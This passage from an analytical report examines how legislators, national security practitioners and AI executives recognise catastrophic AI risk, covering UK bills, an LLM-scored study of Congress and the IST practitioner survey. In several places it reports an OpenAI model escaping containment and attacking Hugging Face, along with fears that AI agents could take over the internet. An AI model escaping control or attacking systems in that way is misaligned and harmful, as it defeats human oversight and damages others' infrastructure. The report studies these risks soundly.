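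MPs voted on three other proposals that day but not on NC12, and the Commons passed the Bill without it. We therefore know who sponsored the clause, but not how many MPs would have supported it or whether the party leaderships would have opposed it.

The idea came up again in the Lords when Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. In early September the Bill was in Grand Committee, where peers discuss amendments but can't hold recorded votes.

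### The proposed ban and the government's plans

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict work that could lead to it, and require the government to seek a global ban. Offenders could face large fines or prison.

The bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security by displacing or getting around the human authorities responsible for it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A system far short of superintelligence in the usual sense could therefore qualify if it were good enough at hacking and evading shutdown.

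Backbenchers' bills seldom become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the ban but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Members often introduce such bills to draw attention to a subject, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. The bill is therefore good evidence of Sobel's position, and the refusal is evidence of the government's, but the bill is weak evidence of whether Parliament is close to a decision.

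Six days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (2026). A committee's formal recommendation carries more weight than a backbencher's bill, but a law proposed on human rights grounds could deal mainly with discrimination and privacy rather than AI risk.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year repeated the promise. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs that she was thinking of "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one large bill. By July 2026 a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, which raises the standing of AI policy in general. But the government's *Artificial intelligence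 update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced systems.

As of September 2026, no decision was scheduled. Clement-Jones's proposal could still change that, because peers can vote on amendments once a bill leaves Grand Committee.

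## A language model's reading of every Congress member's statements in January 2026

ControlAI's signatures cover only politicians who were asked to sign. Researchers can instead collect what every member of a legislature has already said in public, and language models have made this cheap. *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) reports the results of one such search, which covered the US Congress and cost a few hundred dollars. It was published on 16 January 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a regular subject.

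Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual tasks, a lower level of ability than superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI soon may fear it, or may only want America to build it before China does, so belief in AGI has to be counted separately from concern about AI risk.

### From search to score

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI and compiled quotations and notes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on how "AGI-pilled" they were (internet slang for being convinced that AGI is a serious prospect), how concerned they were about existential risk (specified in the instructions as a risk to humanity and not just to the United States), and how far rivalry with China drove their views on AI. zroe1 then plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack,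 a website that tracks Congress.

On the China scale, a member scored 0 for not mentioning China or thinking it irrelevant, 50 for citing China as one motive among several, and 100 for citing it as the only motive and treating the race as a serious concern.

zroe1 calculated each member's score by averaging GPT-4o's possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model gave a 60 per cent chance to a score of 90 and a 40 per cent chance to 30, the member would get 66. This makes the result less random than using a single answer, but a 66 could mean either that the member is moderately concerned or that the quotation was ambiguous and the model split its probability between two readings.

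Claude found no substantial quotations on AI for 151 members. Among the rest, roughly 20 took AGI seriously, with no obvious split between left and right. The scores for existential risk looked mostly like noise, though most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats. Members of both parties talked a lot about China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

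### Counting the list by hand

The post lists 21 members who take AGI seriously, with a label for each and usually a quotation. According to the labels, 14 are also at least somewhat concerned about catastrophe: the independent senator Bernie Sanders, the Democrats Blumenthal, Foster, Murphy, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz, Lieu, Beyer, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, and the Republicans Rounds, Crenshaw, Hawley and Moran. The other seven are mainly or only worried about losing a race to China: the Republicans Crawford, Guthrie, Westerman, Mace, Burlison and Ricketts, and the Democrat Slotkin.

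| Group, by the post's labels | Members | Republicans | Democrats and Sanders | Share of Congress | Share of members with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about catastrophe | 14 | 4 | 10 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Mainly or only the race with China | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Whole list | 21 | 10 | 11 | 3.9% | 5.5% |

These shares assume that all 535 voting seats were filled, which leaves 384 members with quotations. A few vacancies would barely change them.

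Members who believe in AGI are split almost evenly between the parties, but more Democrats than Republicans are concerned about catastrophe. Only 14 members are in that second group, so three or four more Republicans would make the difference look much smaller.

On this evidence Congress scores 1 for recognition, because a score of 2 would require about 134 concerned members. The share is lower than the 7 per cent of British MPs who signed ControlAI's statement, but that doesn't show that MPs were more worried, because campaigners had asked them to sign, whereas zroe1 counted only what members of Congress had happened to say.

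### Quotations that do not fit their labels

Based on the quotes in the post, eight of the 14 clearly voice concern about AI risk as defined here: Sanders, Foster, Sherman, Lieu, Beyer, Rounds, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda. Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control could produce an independent AGI that every country would have to contend with. Mike Rounds is labelled only "somewhat" concerned about safety, but he warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create new pandemics, which is clearly catastrophic misuse.

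The evidence for the other six is weaker:

- Debbie Wasserman Schultz said that experts call AI an existential threat and that "We might want to listen". This is close to agreeing with them, but not quite the same.
- Nathaniel Moran wanted investment in ways to understand and control AI systems, without saying what he feared.
- Chris Murphy worried that democracy could collapse under AI's economic and spiritual effects, which is a grave fear but a different one.
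- Josh Hawley said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which could mean many things.
- Dan Crenshaw has no quotation at all, only a note that he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI.
- Richard Blumenthal's quotation says only that the matter is urgent and that the future is "here and now".

The label is probably right for Blumenthal, but the quotation is badly chosen. The U.S. Congress transcript of that July 2023 hearing shows that he immediately went on to discuss severe biological dangers that witnesses thought might be two years away. In his office's account of the hearing, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, he asks about "superhuman AI" that could develop a pandemic virus on its own. Adding him, Wasserman Schultz and Moran brings the count to 11, or 2.1 per cent of Congress. Without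 them, the share is 1.5 per cent.

Some of the China labels are doubtful too. The model labeled Eric Burlison as concerned only about losing to China, but in his quotation he says AI will be one of the century's most consequential technologies and mentions neither China nor AGI. Elissa Slotkin compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked who should use them and under what rules, which sounds at least as much like a worry about danger as about rivalry. Bruce Westerman said humankind might have been better off without AI, but that it was now a race. He seems to hold both views, so a single label leaves one out.

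Raja Krishnamoorthi is a clearer example of the same difficulty. In a House hearing on 25 June 2025, he played a clip from *The Matrix* and described an AI army that had broken free of human control. According to the U.S. Congress (2025) transcript, he then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. A coder who had to choose between catastrophe and China as his concern would leave the other unrecorded.

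### Silence, old statements and noisy scores

The 151 members without quotations may be indifferent to AI, or they may be worried but have had no occasion to say so. Some may have spoken at a local event that Claude's search did not find. The share of Congress that is concerned would be 2.6 per cent if it included only the 14, and 31 per cent if it also included all 151, which would be enough for a recognition score of 2 once they said so. A share of 31 per cent is very implausible, but nothing in the study rules out 5 or 10 per cent. The China scale makes the mistake of treating silence as dismissal, since a member who never mentions China gets the same 0 as one who has considered the rivalry and dismissed it.

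The list also leaves people out by design, because it starts from belief in AGI. A member who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen, but never spoke about human-level AI, might not appear on it. Other omissions look accidental. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, an account of the June 2025 hearing, lists the Florida Republican Neal Dunn among the questioners. One observer called that hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had held. Moran and Tokuda, who also asked questions there, are on zroe1's list, but Dunn is not.

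Several quotations are old. Brad Sherman's warning that a new intelligent species might do to us what we did to the Neanderthals comes from *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), which he updated in 2013. That speech covered genetic engineering as well as computers. In the Congressional Record's *Issues of the Day* (2023), he said the subject "will not affect us until the second half of this century". He has plainly worried about this for longer than almost anyone in Congress, but his 2023 statement makes him an odd choice for a list of people who think AGI is close.

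In his main quotation, from a 2023 TIME profile, Ted Lieu compares AI to a steam engine that is about to become a supersonic jet. The comparison shows as much excitement as fear, but his concern is real. In a TEDx talk that his office publicised, he put AI that can destroy the world first among three kinds of danger, and in the summer of 2026 he and Moran introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Lieu's office, 2026).

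zroe1 is candid about most of these weaknesses. The post warns that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds and that the scores are noisy. zroe1 had an AI write much of the code, checked every quotation in the post against its source but only a sample of the scores, and agreed with a commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* that it would be good to add a verification pass. Checking the quotations is valuable because language models sometimes invent them. But a genuine quotation can still be 18 years old or irrelevant to its label.

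The post also notes cautiously that concern about existential risk seems higher at both political extremes than in the middle. Another commenter pointed out that the plot could suggest this pattern even if it didn't exist, because Congress has few moderates. Suppose 450 members sit towards the two ends and 50 in the middle, and 4 per cent of each group are very concerned. The plot would then show 18 dots near the top at the ends and two in the middle, which would look like a U even though moderates were just as likely to be very concerned.

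### What coded statements can replace

A commenter who works in policy objected that the study measures what members say rather than what they believe, and that some members who speak well about a problem vote against every bill to address it. The obvious alternative is to ask members privately, and researchers in other fields have compared the two approaches.

Schaub and Metz (2020), in *Comparing Discourse and Policy Network Approaches*, studied a German debate about traces of drugs and chemicals in rivers. They surveyed 27 organisations that had helped to revise the rules, and separately coded 303 statements by 63 organisations in newspaper articles. Both sources covered the same four proposals and showed broad agreement without hostile camps. Either source would have been enough to find out whether the field was divided.

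The newspapers were a worse guide to who was involved. Groups that wanted change, such as environmental organisations, made up about 45 per cent of the participants in the press but 25 per cent in the survey. Groups with an interest in the status quo, mostly in industry and farming, made up about 10 per cent in the press and 25 per cent in the survey. Most organisations in the survey took a position on all four proposals, while many in the press spoke about only one or two, usually to support them. A count of statements on AI risk could be misleading in the same way, because a senator who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to say so until somebody proposes a law. The statements will therefore tend to come from people who are worried.

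Private answers can also be unreliable. In *Are responses to official consultations and stakeholder surveys reliable guides*, Ingold, Varone and colleagues (2020) compared what Swiss organisations wrote in official consultations on climate, energy and water policy with what the same organisations said in a confidential survey soon afterwards. The two differed substantially. Organisations tended to rate policies more favourably in the survey, and those that had lost the political fight changed the most. They may have been more honest in private, or they may have accepted their defeat, since the survey came after the decision. A survey of Congress taken just after a vote on AI could therefore understate how strongly the losing side had objected.

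Asking well-informed people about others works fairly well for familiar subjects. *How and why party position estimates* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2021) found that experts and party politicians agreed more closely with each other than with the parties' manifestos about where parties stood on the left-right scale. On the European Union, neither approach was clearly more valid. AI risk is a newer issue than European integration, so informants may know even less about where their colleagues stand on it.

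Coded statements are better than a survey for measuring public positions, because the statement is the thing being measured. Researchers can also code statements from years when nobody ran a survey. Coded statements give only a minimum for recognition, since people can accept a danger without mentioning it in public. They are least useful for measuring serious discussion, because a member's speech seldom shows how much time her staff have spent on the subject.

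### Checking the model with two human coders

Language models can score political texts well when given the text. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), scores from GPT-4o and two other commercial models accounted for 82 to 84 per cent of the variation in human ratings of 250 news segments. zroe1's models had a harder task because one of them also had to find the text. Checking only the scoring would not reveal a speech that the search had missed.

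Human coders would therefore have to do some searching themselves, and they would need better instructions than the model had. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) has human coders rate a random sample using the same prompt as the AI. This tests whether the model applies the prompt as a person would, but if the prompt confuses fear of catastrophe with belief in AGI, the people and the model will make the same mistake and agree. Coders reading Congress members' statements should instead record separately whether the member expects AGI, fears a catastrophe and worries about China, along with the date of each statement.

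*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses random samples of 100 texts for its checks. That is reasonable for sorting manifesto sentences into economic policy, social policy and neither, but a random 100 members of Congress would include only about three who feared an AI catastrophe. A better sample would contain all 21 listed members and 79 drawn at random from the other 514. Two coders would search for statements by each of the 100 and decide, without seeing the model's labels or each other's answers, whether the member had voiced concern about AI risk. Suppose they reached these results, which are invented:

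| | Coder B: concerned | Coder B: not concerned |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: concerned** | 10 | 4 |
| **Coder A: not concerned** | 2 | 84 |

The two coders agree on 94 members out of 100, but that figure overstates their reliability because most members are easy cases. They agreed on only ten of the 16 members whom at least one of them called concerned. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for chance agreement. Coder A called 14 per cent of members concerned and coder B 12 per cent, so they would agree on about 77 per cent of members even if they had answered at random at those rates. Kappa is their agreement above that level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it: (0.94 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774), or about 0.73. Many researchers would accept that, though a third reader would still need to review the six disagreements.

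Those six should stay in the comparison with the model. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one measure of accuracy only for items on which its coders agreed, and rightly calls it an upper bound because it leaves out the hardest cases.

Suppose the third reader judges three of the six to be concerned, which makes 13 in all. The model would then have been right about 11 of the 14 members it called concerned, which is respectable, but it would have missed two of the 79 sampled members who were not on its list. At that rate, 2.5 per cent, it would have missed 13 of the 514 unlisted members. The best estimate for Congress would rise from 14 to 24, and more than half of the concerned members would be missing from the list. Because the estimate rests on only two missed members, the true number missing could be anywhere from about two to 45, so the coders would need to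 search for many more of the unlisted members before anyone relied on the total.

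## A survey of 111 national security practitioners in 2026

Many people who influence AI policy, especially in defence and intelligence, never make speeches about it, but a confidential survey can reach some of them. In the spring and summer of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions about advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) describes the methods and results in enough detail to check most of the headline figures. The survey is good evidence of what these practitioners believed, but much weaker evidence of what their offices were doing.

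### Funding, recruitment and questions

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began the AI Risk Barometer project in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI policy organisation, paid for the project and was a partner in it. According to IST's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the two planned from the start to ask about "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario". FLI has an interest in the answers because it publishes a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

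IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, advised on the questions, and two of the report's four authors work there. FLI's money probably had more effect, if any, on which questions IST asked and which results it publicised than on the answers. Some of the answers do little to support a ban. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, for example, 38 per cent of respondents chose a balance, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed.

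IST collected responses from 30 April to 15 July 2026. It used a convenience sample, inviting people it could reach through its professional networks and then asking participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people (32 per cent) completed the survey. IST offered participants $150 for 30 to 50 minutes of their time. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online.

All respondents received the sections on general risks, warfare and policy. They could also answer specialist sections on cybersecurity (42 people did so), nuclear weapons (42) and chemical and biological weapons (25). IST calculated each percentage from the people who gave a valid answer to that question, so the same percentage can represent very different numbers of people.

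| Subject of the question | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to US national security | Adversarial misuse 72%, automated disinformation 51%, security flaws in AI systems 39%, people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% | Everyone who answered |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, middle half 15% to 75%. 87% of respondents said 10% or more | Everyone who answered |
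| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% of respondents said 5% or more, including 26% who said 10% or more | Everyone who answered |
| Highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | Below 1%: 35% of respondents. 5% or more: 26%. Too uncertain to say: 24% | Everyone who answered |
| Estimated risk of catastrophe compared with the respondent's own limit | Above it 45%, in the same range 16%, below it 39% | 56 people who gave both figures |

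### Misuse and loss of control

Adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, came first by 21 percentage points. Much of it fits this report's definition of AI risk, although many cyberattacks would be too small. Disinformation, which came second, falls outside the definition. IST showed everyone the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large lead.

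Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland put a similar question to 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. Weapons and cyberattacks came first there too, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts put them in their top three, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts had 24 categories to choose from, including separate ones for dangerous capabilities and for weapons, so their votes were bound to be more spread out. The almost threefold difference between the surveys therefore doesn't show that security practitioners worry that much more about misuse.

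The survey's most quoted number, from its question on loss of control, is also its most commonly misread. The median probability respondents gave for losing control of AI within ten years was 33 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but wrongly claims that 33 per cent of respondents expected this to happen. If all 111 respondents had put the chance at exactly 33 per cent, the median would be the same, but none of them would have thought loss of control more likely than not.

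Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, made a similar mistake at the launch. Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. At least half of the respondents gave this a probability of 33 per cent or lower. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, is more accurate.

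The median also does not show how much respondents disagreed. A quarter gave 15 per cent or less and a quarter gave 75 per cent or more. Answers clustered towards the two ends, so few were close to the median. "At least 10 per cent" is a safer summary because 87 per cent of respondents gave a figure in that range.

These figures are more useful as a sign of how worried people were than as a measurement of the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has put the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Some of IST's respondents also had trouble with the format. They had to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of reaching certain levels of AI. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, such as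 a 90 per cent date before the 50 per cent date, and two more gave them exactly backwards.

Eighty-seven per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI systems within ten years. Only 26 per cent saw as high a chance of a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, even though that question covers a longer period and includes misuse. If much the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten put loss of control at 10 per cent or more without putting catastrophe that high. They may have expected AI systems to escape but do limited damage, like a computer worm that circulates for years without anyone being able to delete every copy. The 87 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how many respondents saw a serious chance of catastrophe.

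The wording of the catastrophe question matters just as much. The experts in the MIT study judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results within five years, which sounds far more alarming than IST's findings. But a catastrophe in that study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

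### Acceptable risk

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also wanted to know how much danger policymakers would accept in return for AI's benefits. Its *AI Risk Barometer* page describes the search for a "Compton Constant" for AI, an idea taken from Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

IST's press release led with the finding that 61 per cent of respondents rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61 per cent is about 34 people, or 31 per cent of the sample. The press release attributes the view to a majority of national security experts and doesn't give the number who answered.

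The 61 per cent of the 56 who put the risk "at or above" their limit include about 25 people who chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and another nine who chose the same range for both. Some of those nine may have thought the risk was acceptable. For example, someone who put the risk at 2 per cent and her limit at 4 per cent would have chosen "one percent to under five percent" twice, and IST would have counted her in the 61 per cent. According to the heading of one chart in the report, most experts place the risk above their threshold, but the correct figure is 45 per cent.

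A respondent's estimate of the risk could also exceed her limit even if she was not very worried. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent but would accept only 0.1 per cent is in the same group as someone who thinks catastrophe is likely. It is still striking that 25 people with careers in or around national security thought the country was running a larger risk than it should. But the comparison combines a belief about AI with a value judgment, so a later change in the 61 per cent could come from a change in either.

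### Who answered

The respondents were senior. Ninety-seven of them, or about 87 per cent, were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

IST does not separate current from former officials. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that "many" respondents were still serving, but Mauro gives no number. The difference matters for measuring a political agenda because a former official can't report what her old office did last month, even if she understands the danger well and still has influence with old colleagues. She may also now work for a company or campaign group with a position on AI. If only 20 of the 97 were still in office, the survey would mostly describe the views of people who had left.

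The figures for individual departments are also easy to misread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page lists Congress at 17 per cent without giving a base, but the full report shows that this is a share of respondents with government experience, not of all 111. That is about 16 people, or 14 per cent of the sample. The category covers current and former members, their staff and employees of support agencies, so possibly none of the 16 worked in Congress in 2026. The survey therefore can't supply the missing data on the 151 members for whom an AI search found no substantial statement.

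DiMolfetta makes the same mistake when he writes that nearly half of respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The 47 per cent figure covers only respondents with government experience, so the share of the whole sample is about 41 per cent.

More than 93 per cent of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Their answers were therefore better informed, but poor evidence of how far concern had spread. A practitioner who had never thought about AI risk was unlikely to be in IST's network, to be recommended by someone who was, or to spend 40 minutes on the questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix on limitations that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Cybersecurity Dive called the report a high-quality snapshot of the fears and expectations behind AI policy conversations,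 which is fair if it means those of people already in the conversations.

The 239 people who were invited but did not complete the survey add more uncertainty. Suppose all 111 respondents answered the question about loss of control, so that 97 of them gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If all 239 would have given a lower probability, the share among everyone invited would be 28 per cent. If all of them would have given at least 10 per cent, it would be 96 per cent. Many were probably busy, so the low figure is very unlikely, but the survey data can't show where in that range the true share lies. Even a 100 per cent response rate would not have made IST's contacts representative of the government.

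### Belief and institutional attention

People in government do not choose most of their work. An official whose job is buying trucks may spend the whole year doing that, even if she thinks there is a one in three chance of losing control of AI. Her superiors may have other priorities, or she may think her agency could do nothing useful about AI. An emergency planner may also spend months on a disaster he considers very unlikely, because a law requires a plan for it.

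Consider a hypothetical pair of agencies, each with 20 senior officials. All the officials in the first put the chance of losing control of AI at 40 per cent, but none has an assignment on it. Those in the second all put it at 5 per cent, but their director has had two of them working on a response plan since January. A survey of beliefs would rank the first agency far higher. The test of serious discussion would give the first agency a 0 and the second a 2, because the second has staff with a continuing assignment.

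In their foreword to the report, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan call the "gap between judgment and action" the finding that underlies all the others. They may well be right, but the survey directly measured only the judgment. Their evidence for the lack of action comes mostly from respondents' written comments.

The closest thing to a question about working time was a background question, in which 85 per cent of respondents said that they worked on identifying, analysing or developing strategies for AI risks and opportunities. The word "opportunities" makes this almost useless for measuring attention to AI risk, since it would include an officer choosing software to sort satellite images. The figure also includes academics and people in companies. And because IST looked for people with relevant expertise, it would have found a high percentage even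 if very few officials across the government did such work.

IST came closer to an informant question when it asked about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. One person answered, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Others complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and that the government could not test companies' claims for itself. These reports are useful because they come from people who know the institutions. But IST assumed that there was a gap, so a respondent who thought her colleagues were handling AI well had no obvious way to say so. The answers also don't show how much attention colleagues gave AI, since they could understand it poorly and still meet about it every week.

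The report is inconsistent about how many respondents thought loss of control was neglected. According to a summary box, most thought the community does not take the risk seriously enough. The detailed finding attributes concern about these questions to "a smaller but insistent group", and adds that respondents noted about as often that there was no framework for acting on a warning. IST used language models to help identify themes in the comments, and its staff then read every answer, but it gives no count for this theme. The detailed finding is probably safer to rely on, and it suggests that only a minority of respondents thought the risk was neglected.

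Several questions did deal with institutional readiness:

- Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent of respondents chose speed of response, 48 per cent legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 per cent coordination between government and companies.
- In the cybersecurity section, none of the 42 respondents was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope, and 28 per cent were somewhat confident. Another 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation.
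- In the nuclear section, also answered by 42 people, almost nobody thought that the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

The nuclear question comes closest to measuring the state of an institution, but an institution can be paying attention to a problem and still be unprepared for it. A department might have 50 people working on AI in nuclear systems and still be years from solving the problem. Respondents to that section were also most afraid of false warnings and of officers trusting a machine too readily under pressure, concerns that only partly overlap with loss of control.

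Some kinds of AI risk may get attention more easily because an existing office already handles something similar. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* argues that governments respond quickly to risks connected with cybersecurity, misuse and national security, and more slowly to others. Its example is an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, which the Trump administration issued amid reports that an Anthropic model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. If that account is right, one alarming demonstration prompted more government action than years of private worry, and adversarial misuse, which respondents ranked first, is more likely to get officials' attention than the gradual transfer of decisions to machines.

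A confidential survey can also reveal positions people do not take in public. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that respondents' strong support for mandatory regulation has not led to broad public calls for it. The press release overstates that support. The 93 per cent it cites is the share of the 42 people in the cybersecurity section who, according to the report, endorsed "some form of standard". Only 26 per cent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors, while 36 per cent preferred federal baselines combined with rules for each sector. Still, people who privately favour some regulation could come to support a particular bill.

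The 111 respondents as a group score 2 for recognition, and the other three tests are blank. Well over a quarter treated misuse or loss of control as a real danger, and by ranking misuse as a threat to national security they treated it as a matter for government. The answers were anonymous, so they cannot count as public positions. IST did not ask what offices were doing, so the survey cannot measure serious discussion, and IST chose the mix of institutions itself, so the survey cannot measure breadth. IST also did not ask whether any decision was scheduled.

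### What a second wave could test

The survey closed on 15 July 2026. The following week, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), news emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure that this and other incidents would have influenced the results. IST has called its findings a baseline, and in October it brought together people from industry, government and research to discuss what should come next (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*). A second wave of the survey could test Tkeshelashvili's prediction.

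The question about regaining control of an AI system in cyberspace would be the most direct test, because the systems in the July incidents exceeded their scope in much this way. If people who had answered "it depends entirely on implementation" now said they were not confident, the incidents would be a plausible reason. The median probability of losing control would be a worse measure, because the answers cluster at both ends and the median could jump if a few people switched clusters. IST should therefore also report the share of answers above fixed levels such as 10 and 50 per cent.

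Some changes would be hard to detect because the numbers of respondents are small. The 61 per cent figure is based on 56 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the figure for a new group of 56 would have to reach about 79 per cent before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. Surveying the same people again would make smaller changes detectable, provided that IST kept a confidential record linking each person's two sets of answers.

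A rise would still not prove that the July incidents caused it, because companies released new models and governments announced new policies over the same months. IST could partly check this with its existing data by comparing people who answered in May, before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, with people who answered in late June. If the later group was already much more worried, the trend began before the incidents.

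A second wave would be most valuable if it also asked what had happened in each respondent's office since July, such as whether anyone had been assigned to work on loss of control or had drafted a plan for it. If estimates rose while offices did nothing new, that would be far better evidence for Reiner and Shanahan's gap than the first survey could provide. Offices might instead have become busier while beliefs stayed the same, because a minister or a committee had demanded answers. IST has no earlier figures for office activity, so it would have to ask people still in government to remember what their offices were doing in the spring.

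## The public positions of AI company executives

Most of the security practitioners had worked in government, but company executives make many of the decisions that worried them. A chief executive decides when to train a model, how long to test it and whether to release it. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, the security review that the US government introduced for advanced AI models in August 2026 is voluntary. An American drug company, by comparison, has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine. Executives also influence public decisions by advising presidents and legislators, and two of them briefed the UN Security Council.

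AI company executives are unusual policy leaders because they know things that officials don't, such as how an unreleased model behaved in a test, and because regulation could make or cost them a lot of money. A legislator who hears a warning from an executive can't easily check it, and has reason to wonder who would profit if she acted on it.

### From the extinction statement to the employees' letter

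Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Elon Musk did not sign it, but two months earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The May statement called reducing the risk a global priority without specifying who should do what, so signing it is good evidence that an executive recognised the risk, but not that he supported any particular policy.

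In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

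Company leaders supported the letter along with their staff. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and eight of the 20 names at the top of the list are from Anthropic. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Treating the letter and Altman's own remarks as separate evidence of concern would therefore be partly double counting.

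### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about such dangers from them.

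Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

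Amodei asked governments for stricter regulation as the year went on. In January he still thought they should start with a law requiring companies to be open about their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September he wanted them to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A survey that asked only whether he supported regulation would have recorded the same answer each time.

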